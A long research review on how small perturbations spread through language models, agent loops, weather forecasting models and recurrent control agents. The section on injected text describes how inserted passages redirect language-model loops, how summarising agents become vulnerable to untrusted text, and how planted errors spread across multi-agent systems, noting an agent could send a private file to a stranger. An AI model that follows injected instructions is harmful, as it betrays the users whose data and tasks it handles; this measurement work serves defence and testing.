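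A reproducibility test can also miss the problem if it uses only certain text lengths or batch sizes. In one BF16 model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching shifted the token gap at more than half of the steps for texts of 256 tokens, but at none for texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 caused shifts, but a batch of 32 did not. The software apparently added numbers in the same order for some shapes of computation. Tests should therefore use the text lengths and batch sizes that occur in deployment.

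### Different wording or a different answer

Two generated texts can diverge early and still lead to the same result. Du and colleagues ran the code that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generated in BF16 and FP16 precision for 164 problems. The two programs were identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but both passed or both failed for 97.6% (all but four).

Maths answers changed more often. TinyLlama gave the same final number in both formats for 58 of 100 problems. The full texts were identical for 41 of these and differed for the other 17. TinyLlama solved only 2.3% of such problems in another test, so most of the changed answers probably went from one wrong number to another.

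Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers were correct on 19 of 100 maths problems. It solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its total only went from 27 to 28. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got 66% right, the format changed the outcome on 2% of problems. The models also received their prompts in different forms, so it isn't clear whether Llama was more stable because it was better at the problems.

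Finding out whether the same user would get the same decision therefore requires comparing the answers pair by pair. These studies used maths and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. They don't show how often rounding turns a refusal into a harmful answer or makes an agent take a different action.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using FP32 throughout removes nearly all differences, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between set-ups, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

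Du and colleagues' method recomputes the scores in FP32 from the model's last internal vector only when the token gap is below 0.001. This happened at about 1% of steps and slowed generation by less than 4%. With TinyLlama, the method raised exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63% on maths, and from 36% to 61% and from 30% to 55% on two programming benchmarks.

Recomputing the scores at every step worked slightly worse, with agreement between 54% and 60%, and took about 2.5 times as long. Du and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to new differences at steps where the two formats would have agreed anyway. Of the 59 maths texts that had differed, 29 diverged at a step where the gap was above the threshold, so the selective correction didn't apply. The selective method also brought no improvement in batches of eight or more.

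Other methods make the result independent of the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe software that always adds numbers in the same order but runs at about half the speed. LLM-42 generates text quickly and checks every token against a reproducible computation. MarginGate checks only tokens with a small gap, which made up 18.6% of tokens on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to produce fewer small gaps between the best and second-best token scores. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the gap was below 1.5. This threshold was twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they had measured, because rounding can lower the best score and raise the second-best at the same time. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of maths problems.

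| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed between batch sizes | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Changed tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Median gap where a token changed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty made near-ties between tokens rarer but didn't reduce the rounding errors, so the remaining changes occurred at gaps of the same size as before. A system that checks risky tokens would therefore still need the same threshold. The improvement in maths didn't extend to programming, and all the models trained this way had about half a billion parameters or fewer. A 2.9-point loss in accuracy is too large for a method that still leaves more than a third of the answers different, especially if the developer can use FP32 instead.

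### Whether text generation is chaotic

Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show signs of chaos. Tiny changes to the prompt's vectors lead to different texts, while the internal states stay within a limited range. Similar passages within one run stay similar only briefly, and the last layer's states seem to form a fractal pattern. These last two findings describe the shape of a single run, so they don't show that nearby runs separate exponentially. The fractal pattern also broke down when the model sampled its tokens at random. All these results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

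The evidence for exponential growth is weak because the deviation grew in jumps, and an exponential curve usually fitted it poorly. Jaca and colleagues accept that the discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

By the strict definition, the exponent of ordinary greedy generation can't be positive. An infinitesimal perturbation can't change which token scores highest unless there is an exact tie, so both runs write the same tokens. The perturbation can therefore affect the computation at later tokens only through the model's layers. In a 28-layer model, each path crosses at most 28 layers however long the text is, so the number of Jacobians multiplied along it doesn't grow with the text. If the derivatives of the layers are bounded, the deviation grows at most like a power of the text length, and its exponential growth rate per token tends to zero or below.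 A finite perturbation can still change a token and then all the text that follows. The spiking networks that Clark mentions also combine an exponent that isn't positive with sensitivity to finite perturbations.

Another reason for caution, according to Farid, is that the context grows with every token, so statements about loops and attractors can refer only to the most recent tokens.

Lyapunov exponents can be computed for Jones's loops, which feed back a weighted average of token vectors instead of a chosen token, so a small change alters the next input smoothly. The prompt is fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the context doesn't grow. The exponents come from a product of Jacobians of the whole network, one for each step.

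This Jacobian has a factor that depends on how widely the vectors of the likely tokens are spread, divided by the sampling temperature. When one token has nearly all the probability, the spread is close to zero and a perturbation almost disappears. When several tokens have similar probabilities, the perturbation can grow. Near-ties between tokens therefore matter in this system too, but they amplify a perturbation gradually instead of causing a sudden jump.

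Jones found both periodic and chaotic loops in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state could switch a loop from one kind to the other. In one range of settings for the smallest model, 30% of the loops counted as chaotic, and 74% of a random sample of these were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Changing only how requests were grouped into batches altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. In this system, the sign of the exponent is a good guide to whether rounding will change the text.

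Even here, the exponent describes the averaged vectors rather than the tokens. Suppose the same token is always the most probable, but its probability varies chaotically between 60% and 80%. The exponent would be positive, but a reader shown only the most probable token at each step would see the same token repeated forever.

Jones stresses that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system. The positive exponents are relevant to methods that feed averages back, such as Soft Thinking, which averages over only the most probable tokens, but they don't show that ordinary text generation is chaotic. For an ordinary model, first-divergence times and the share of changed answers describe sensitivity better than an exponent does.

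That sensitivity also depends on what the model is writing. Farid found that when GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models, get stuck repeating a phrase, the token gap widens with each repetition and then levels off. A rounding error that could change the course of an open-ended argument would probably leave such a loop unchanged.

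## Injected text and errors in language-model loops

A language model that works in a loop can pick up a false or hostile sentence from a web page, another program or its own earlier mistake. Once in the context, that sentence can affect every later step. Inserted text is a large perturbation from the start, whereas rounding differences don't show in the output until they change a token. The main question for a tester is therefore whether the inserted text has a lasting effect.

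### Three outcomes

Kaplanski uses three runs from each starting text. Runs A and B proceed undisturbed, and run C receives the inserted text at a fixed step. A rule chosen in advance then sorts the end states into groups. For prose, the groups can be clusters of similar texts. For a coding agent, they can be the sets of tests that its final program passes. The comparison gives three outcomes:

- *Raw switching* is the share of C runs that end in a different group from their twin A.
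- *Net switching* is raw switching minus the random baseline, the share of A–B pairs that end in different groups.
- *Persistent escape* is the share of C runs that change groups at the insertion and are still displaced at the end. The loose version accepts any group other than the original one, while the strict version accepts only the group that the run first jumped to.

Kaplanski didn't match the random draws of A and B, which would have lowered the baseline.

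Persistent escape is the wrong measure if a single step can cause harm. An agent that follows an injected instruction once and then returns to its task may already have sent a private file to a stranger.

### How much text changes the end state

In Kaplanski's main experiment, gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, writing up to 120 tokens per step, and the loop appended each output to the context. The text inserted at step 15 came from late in another run of the same loop, so it read like a natural continuation. Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters of the context into a vector and sorted the vectors into 12 clusters. Each dose had 200 runs.

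| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Injecting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, is enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their twins. Three estimation methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens. The 95% interval is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the prompts came from only five families.

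The 40-token figure is less alarming given that undisturbed pairs already ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. Inserting 50 tokens raised that rate by only 16 percentage points. The increase at 400 tokens was 32 points, about half of the 65 points possible above the baseline.

The content of the inserted text also matters. In a smaller pilot, unrelated encyclopedia-style text at doses of 20 to 400 tokens switched only 22% to 26% of the runs, no more than expected by chance. A test using only such text would have made this loop look insensitive to insertions. Kaplanski didn't search for the most effective text, so an attacker might need fewer tokens.

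### Clipped and full memory

The main loop kept only the last 12,000 characters of its context. Kaplanski reports that persistent escape in the loose sense reached about 36% at 400 tokens in this loop. When the loop kept its full history, it passed 50% near the same dose:

| Inserted tokens, full history | Changed cluster at insertion | Persistent escape (loose) | Persistent escape (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
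| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

Kaplanski argues that the clipped loop drops the inserted text before the run ends and then gradually returns to its earlier course. This is plausible for large insertions, but the paper's results at 400 tokens fit the explanation poorly.

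The 36% figure appears to be wrong. Of the 200 runs in the clipped loop, 69 changed clusters at the insertion. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 were in a third one, and 13 had returned to the original. That makes 56 lasting departures, or 28% of all runs. With these counts the figure can't be 36%, since only 34.5% of the runs changed clusters at the insertion.

Most of the gap between the two loops also arises too early for memory to explain it. At step 15 the context held about 10,000 characters and the insertion added about 1,600, so the clipped loop hadn't yet dropped anything. But 68% of the runs with full history changed clusters at that step, compared with 34.5% of the clipped runs. Among the runs that moved, almost the same share stayed away with full history (78%) as with clipping (81%). At the rate the model was writing, the inserted text would still have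 been within the last 12,000 characters when the run ended. If Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately for each experiment, different cluster boundaries could account for part of the gap. Sorting both sets of runs into the same clusters would show whether they do.

The timing of the measurement especially affects the strict version. Right after a 400-token insertion, the inserted text made up about 40% of what Kaplanski measured, so a jump at that step partly reflects the inserted words rather than the model's reaction. This helps explain the odd dip at 2,000 tokens. Recording the new cluster three steps later halved the dip, and running the loop for another 50 steps reduced it by 73%.

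### When the insertion overwrites the context

Some loops replace their context at every step, for example by keeping only the latest summary. If a tester replaces the model's output with other text, that text becomes the entire next context. The run then restarts from the inserted text, so a change in its course is weak evidence of how easily the model is swayed.

Kaplanski separated the two effects by also showing the model the text for only one step and using the model's own output as the next state. The table gives raw switching for 50 runs per condition.

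| Loop | Inserted tokens | Text written into the context | Text visible for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue and append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise, negate and replace | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise, negate and replace | 200 | 92% | 12% |

The rule that updates the context makes the replacing loops look extremely fragile in the third column and fairly robust in the fourth. In practice, an agent that condenses its notes into a summary is at risk if untrusted text gets into the summary, because the older instructions that might have counteracted it are gone.

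In the appending loop, one step of exposure had almost no measurable effect, since the switching rates of 36% and 40% are close to the random baseline of 34.7%. For the replacing loops, the results table lists 0% switching for the controls. Each control was probably compared with itself, so the 0% isn't a random baseline and net switching remains unknown.

These results all come from one author's preprint. The main model is small and dated, and the only replication used gpt-4.1-nano, a model from the same company. The clusters measure whether texts are similar, not whether they are true or whether an agent obeyed an attacker. The three outcomes and the baseline are more useful to other testers than the specific doses.

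### A false fact in a textual world model

A textual world model predicts in words how a situation will change after a series of actions. Its predictions can be checked against a known right answer, so a tester can measure whether a perturbation makes them less accurate, not just whether it changes them. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted a false fact into a model's description of the current state of a simulated company. The false fact was an outside loss of $5,000 a week. They then scored the model's predictions of cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and open issues for up to ten steps ahead.

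Wang and colleagues compared two designs. The recursive model predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. The structured model reads the starting state and all planned actions once, then writes a list of changes that a program applies. They first trained the structured model on selected examples from a larger model (distillation), then improved it with reinforcement learning. Scores run from 0 to 100.

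| | Recursive | Structured, distilled | Structured, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the false fact | 80.0 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Points lost, one step ahead | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Points lost, ten steps ahead | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Points lost, average of ten horizons | 11.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Average loss from an irrelevant fact | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

In the recursive model, the damage persists without clearly growing, fluctuating between 8.0 and 13.6 points over the ten horizons. In the structured models, it tends to fade.

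Feedback can't fully explain the losses, because the recursive model already loses 8.0 points and the fully trained one 3.0 at one step ahead, before either has read back any prediction. Training seems to have made the fully trained model less dependent on the inserted fact even at this first step. This is an advantage only if the model still reacts to true facts. Wang and colleagues showed that its predictions respond to planned actions, but they didn't test whether it would take an inserted true cash loss into account.

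### Wrong steps in a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next. To test recovery, researchers write an error into a partial chain and let the model finish it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a set of 100 maths problems in which GPT-4o-mini wrote one flawed step, such as a flipped sign. Because the error comes from another model, it may be easier or harder to catch than one the tested model would make. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) comes closer to real use by disturbing a model's own chain at fixed points. In that study, a change of style alone could impair recovery, and recovery took additional computation.

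An early error can lower a model's final accuracy even when the text that follows invites a new approach. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered a correct first step and followed it with "Alternatively", and final accuracy still dropped substantially.

The final answer doesn't show how a model dealt with the error, so *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations into three types: the model carries on as if the error weren't there, corrects it, or follows it to a wrong answer. If the model follows the error for a while and then reaches the right answer through a second, compensating mistake, the sorting rule counts the run as unaffected. A tester who wants to know about recovery should count such runs separately, because the model reached the right answer by luck.

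Asking a model to correct its own errors without outside feedback doesn't reliably raise accuracy and can lower it, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026). The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which this kind of self-correction is especially bad at finding.

### Models that read their own mistakes

An error can stay in the context unchanged, or it can make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated these effects with a simple task. In each turn the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

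By this measure, an old error doesn't by itself lower accuracy on later turns, because the total stays off by the same amount. Yet accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect with an error-free history, did worse as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

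Wrong earlier answers did not make Qwen3 models less accurate when the models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards success at the task more than plausible continuation. Another is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the context. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

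The running-total task may overstate the effect on easier tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model that only had to add 1 to a written counter kept count under conditions where the running total had failed.

High accuracy on a problem protects some models more than others from the effect of wrong answers earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on each problem with and without those wrong answers. After two wrong turns, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For Gemma2 9B, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong turns to about zero after ten, at which point a normal benchmark score would not help predict which problems the model still solves.

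### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output is another's input. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures how errors change along such a chain with an amplification factor, which is below 1 if errors weakened overall and above 1 if they grew. This factor is a gain measured at the last step, so it can hide a peak earlier in the chain. If two agents each increase an error score by 30% and a third cuts it by 40%, the factor is about 1.01, even though the score was 69% above its starting value after the second agent. If the second agent can act on its output, the final factor doesn't reflect the danger.

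*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's system-level instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In five of six frameworks, every agent did, including in set-ups with reviewers. Agents normally treat system-level instructions as authoritative, so the result may overstate how far an ordinary error would spread. Repetition also helps an error spread. If each message has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three independent messages have a 66% chance.

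Measuring each agent separately can show where to intervene. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how each agent responds to errors in its input and combined these estimates into a prediction for the whole system. Across six workflows, the predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

### Whether accuracy must fall as (1−e)ⁿ

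People often argue that long outputs are bound to fail. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1−e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With e = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. Sinha and colleagues trace the underlying assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

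The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. The previous section used it to calculate the chance that two texts stay identical. It fits that case better, because texts that have differed once can't become identical again, whereas a wrong calculation can still lead to a right answer.

To see what correction does, suppose that a correct run goes wrong with probability e at each step and that a wrong run recovers with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is

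P(n) = r/(e+r) + (e/(e+r)) × (1−e−r)ⁿ.

Without recovery (r = 0) this is (1−e)ⁿ. With any recovery, accuracy levels off at r/(e+r). The table uses e = 1%.

| Steps | No recovery | r = 1% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 68.2% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for self-reinforcing errors, in which each error raises the risk of later ones. The chance of failure at step t is q(1+c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the risk reaches 7.1% by step 100, and the expected number of errors over those 100 steps is 3.1, compared with 1 if the risk stayed at 1%. The formula isn't fitted to data, and with these values it gives probabilities above 100% after about 233 steps.

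Self-reinforcement begins only after the first error, so it can't change the chance of a flawless run, (1−e)ⁿ. It therefore doesn't affect the success rate when one error ruins the task, but it can greatly affect accuracy when errors are repairable. In the table, if earlier mistakes cut the recovery rate from 5% to 1%, long-run accuracy would fall from 83% to 50%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few decisive tokens determine whether a long text is correct. If a text of 10,000 tokens has 20 such tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, the text is correct 82% of the time. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy stays flat as the context grows when the answer depends on a single fact. Accuracy can still fall steeply when the number of facts needed grows with the context.

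Even where the formula holds, small reductions in the error rate e have large effects. When e is 1%, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the number of steps to 693 for the same chance. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added as many as 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that would mean an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

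Reasoning models recover from some errors, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that accuracy must fall as (1−e)ⁿ. These studies don't establish a general recovery rate, because recovery depends on the error, its position and what remains in the context.

An accuracy curve alone isn't enough to determine the recovery rate r. Suppose no run ever recovers, half of the tasks carry no risk of error, and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. Average accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ, which exactly matches the column for r = 1%. Inserting errors into individual runs distinguishes the two cases, because runs return to the right answer only when r is above zero.

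## Forecasting models and controllers

How much a perturbation should grow depends on the system a model predicts or controls. Small differences in the atmosphere grow, so a weather model should amplify them about as fast as the atmosphere does. If the model were contracting, forecasts from different starting conditions would converge on the same weather and look certain when they shouldn't. A controller should usually shrink deviations, for example by bringing a drone back on course after a gust.

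Both rules have exceptions. A pendulum loses energy to friction, so deviations fade in a good model of it. A robot that has found a blocked corridor should remember it, so the resulting difference in its memory should last.

### Training a network on a chaotic system

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove that a recurrent network's gradients stay bounded, however long the sequence is, if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle. If it settles into chaos, the gradients diverge as the sequence gets longer, from almost every starting state. The proof covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks.

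The gradient contains the same product of Jacobians that carries perturbations forward, and a positive Lyapunov exponent makes this product grow exponentially. Mikhaeil and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, where the exponent is 0.015 per step. A small difference therefore doubles in about 46 steps and grows by a factor of about 3.3 million in 1,000.

Their remedy is *sparse teacher forcing*. During training, the network runs freely for τ steps. The method then replaces its hidden state with one computed from the real data, which also cuts the chain of Jacobians. They recommend choosing τ close to the time in which a small error doubles:

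τ = ln 2 / λ,

where λ is the largest exponent of the real system, estimated from the data before training. If τ is too long, the gradients explode. If it is too short, the network never learns what happens over longer periods. An LSTM reproduced the Lorenz system well with τ = 30, but not with 5 or 200.

Mikhaeil and colleagues judged the networks by the range of states they visited and the frequencies in their output. Step-by-step error is a poor measure here because even a nearly perfect model of a chaotic system soon diverges from the recorded run. The best τ was close to the doubling time in several simulated systems and in temperature records from a German weather station. Gradient clipping gave much worse results, even with LSTMs. Windows of the same length also failed when each started from zero or from the network's own last state, so correcting the state matters as well as shortening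 the gradient.

Researchers have continued to work on teacher forcing, for example in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023). One option is to move the state only a fraction α of the way towards the data, but at every step. This multiplies each Jacobian by 1 − α, so in the Lorenz example an α of about 1.5% would cancel the average growth.

### Tiny errors in weather models

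Errors in weather forecasts grow in two ways. Errors as large as those in today's observations grow steadily, roughly doubling in a day or two. Much smaller errors first grow far faster, mainly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. Reducing the initial error therefore helps less and less, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

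Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether the AI model Pangu-Weather reproduces both kinds of growth. They compared it with ICON, a model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. In one experiment the differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in the other they were a thousand times smaller.

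Selz and Craig measured the variance of the winds across the five forecasts. Variance is a squared quantity, so the table uses its square root so that the gains are comparable with those elsewhere in this report. The ICON figures in the second row are rough because Selz and Craig report the difference between the models only as five orders of magnitude in variance.

| Initial differences | Gain after 72 hours, ICON | Gain after 72 hours, Pangu | Growth rate per day, ICON | Growth rate per day, Pangu |
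|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current uncertainty | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| One thousandth of it | About 550 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.19 |

With realistic initial errors, Pangu and ICON gave fairly similar results. Pangu's spread fell on the first day, but then grew at a similar rate to ICON's. With tiny initial errors, Pangu reproduced almost none of the growth.

The two rows show that reducing the initial error a thousandfold reduces the difference after three days only about fourfold in ICON, but more than 800-fold in Pangu. A weather service that used Pangu to estimate the value of better observations would greatly overestimate it.

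### Fast growth that came from numerical noise

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test with tiny errors on six AI models: Pangu, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. GenCast uses random noise to make its forecasts, so they gave all its runs the same random draws.

None of the models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth, while others showed growth that came from numerical noise.

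| | ICON | AI models without fast growth | AI models with fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind variance in the first 12 hours | Grows up to about 100,000-fold | Grows slowly or falls slightly | Grows faster, by widely varying amounts |
| Where differences appear | Near rain and storms | Where large initial errors also grow | Spread evenly, like noise |
| Scale of the largest differences | Smaller at first, then larger | Larger from the start | Smaller in some models |

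FourCastNet and NeuralGCM grew tiny errors quickly on a graphics processor, but this growth disappeared on an ordinary processor. Growth that represented the weather wouldn't depend on the processor. The errors also stopped growing at small scales while their variance was at most a tenth of the level that unrelated weather patterns would reach. GraphCast, the model closest to ICON, might have scored well for the wrong reason on a test that recorded only the early growth rate.

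AI forecasts tend to be smoother than those of physics-based models. To test whether this might explain the slow growth, Selz and Craig also ran ICON on coarser grids. With an 80 km grid, ICON was about as smooth as most of the AI models, but tiny errors still grew quickly. From about 48 hours on, all the models had similar growth rates.

### Why matching the growth can make forecasts worse

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested this with Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same architecture and loss on data with different amounts of detail.

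Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a largest Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the true one. Networks trained on the full data came close to the true exponent and amplified tiny errors quickly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast processes without reproducing the error growth they cause.

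They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew almost as in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

The Pangu result is harder to interpret than the Lorenz 96 result. The one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast, so its errors have more chances to build up. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than real weather patterns could account for, and the fastest growth wasn't always near rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore don't claim that this version reproduces the true butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 networks with and without fast variables can be compared at the same time step, so that comparison isn't affected by one network running more often than the other.

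A second experiment also suggests that AI weather models learn a smoother system than the real one. Errors should grow very rapidly when the atmosphere is run backwards in time, because friction and other damping processes then amplify them. But a network trained to predict past weather from present weather was skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for one that predicted forwards.

These results qualify the rule that a forecasting model should match the true growth rate of errors, because that rate depends on the size of the error. A model can be nearly right at one size and badly wrong at another. For everyday forecasts, growth from initial errors of today's size matters most. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would begin to dominate if those errors fell to 10–20% of their current size. It may already matter in the tropics and in some extreme weather, where storm clouds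 have a stronger influence.

### How slow growth makes a forecast overconfident

Weather services run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and use the spread between the forecasts to estimate uncertainty. If the initial differences grow too slowly in the model, the spread is too small and the forecast looks more certain than it is.

Suppose a forecast's real error and the spread of its ensemble both start at 1, but the error doubles every two days and the spread doubles every four. After six days, the typical error is 8 but the spread is only 2.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% range calculated from the spread contains the true value only 51% of the time.

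Too little spread in an ensemble distorts the probabilities of rare events most. Suppose a river floods if the true value is 16 above the average forecast. The real chance is 2.3%, but the ensemble gives a probability of about one in 130 million, so no warning would go out. Adding members doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong spread more precise.

Some newer models add random noise during the forecast, so they can produce a realistic spread even if they don't amplify initial errors correctly. But noise that gives the right spread at one time can give the wrong spread at others. In the example, adding enough independent noise each day to make the spread correct on day 6 would make it 2.2 instead of 1.4 on day 1, and 24 instead of 64 on day 12.

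*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of this kind with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each model produced 50 forecasts for five days. At scales of about 4,000 km and above, the spread of each model's forecasts soon matched that of the physics-based ensemble and then grew at the same rate.

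At about 400 km, the spread in NeuralGCM-ENS, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the reference variance and didn't catch up. Chen and colleagues conclude that these AI models reproduce fast growth at small scales poorly. However, the other three models started with about as much spread at this scale as the reference, whose spread had already reached its ceiling. Their spread had little room to grow, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could amplify a smaller error correctly.

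Other evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to one model. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bülte and colleagues in which Pangu underestimated forecast uncertainty with all three kinds of initial perturbation tested. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about a study of GenCast, quotes the researcher Jin-Ho Yoon as saying that the diversity in AI ensembles is "limited by statistical properties rather than grounded in physical law".

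The two studies by Selz and Craig and the one by Chen and colleagues all started their forecasts on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. Tests on more dates would show how much the results depend on the weather that day.

### Agents in mazes and video games

For a controller, the relevant deviation is in the whole system, including the machine or game it controls. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* studies recurrent agents in mazes and in Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The maze agents saw only the nine squares around them on a 10 × 10 grid. They kept their memory each time they returned to the start, so they could use what they had learned in earlier attempts. After several attempts, their hidden states settled into a repeating cycle.

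The researchers measured stability by comparing pairs of runs that started a tiny distance apart and averaging the growth rate of that distance over 1,000 steps. The rates were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for untrained networks. This held for GRU agents in mazes and for GRU and Mamba agents in the game Jumper.

A deviation can grow large before it shrinks, even when the rate is negative, as in the two-by-two example. Over 1,000 steps, a deviation that grows a thousandfold and then shrinks to a thousandth of its original size has a rate of −0.007 per step, the same as one that shrinks steadily to that size. The growth in the first case might crash a vehicle before the deviation shrinks.

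Very small perturbations also test only part of the control loop. These agents choose from a few distinct actions, such as moving left or right. If a perturbation is too small to change an action, both runs receive the same observations, and the test measures only how the network's memory reacts to identical inputs.

Most agents soon returned to their cycle after the larger random disturbances to the hidden state described in the first section. Agents in Bossfight and Bigfish returned more slowly. The paper suggests this is because moving enemies, projectiles and fish disrupt the regular sequence of observations that otherwise draws the hidden state back. Agents still partly recovered on some levels of these two games.

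These results appear only as plots, without recovery times, so we can't use them to set a limit on how long the disturbance lasts. The plots show only the few directions in which the undisturbed run varied most, so they could miss a lasting deviation in another direction. They also don't show whether the disturbance lowered the agent's score.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave agents the hidden state from a successful cycle but randomised all except the few directions most closely related to behaviour. The agents typically found the best route in about 50 steps instead of 250. When the researchers randomised only the behaviour-related directions, the advantage disappeared. An error in these directions could therefore make an agent explore again from the beginning, while a larger error in other directions might do little harm.

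Returning to a stable cycle doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. The researchers started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from a successful run. Many settled into stable cycles, but most of these cycles produced the wrong actions. A large enough disturbance might therefore move an agent's memory into a stable cycle that produces the wrong actions.

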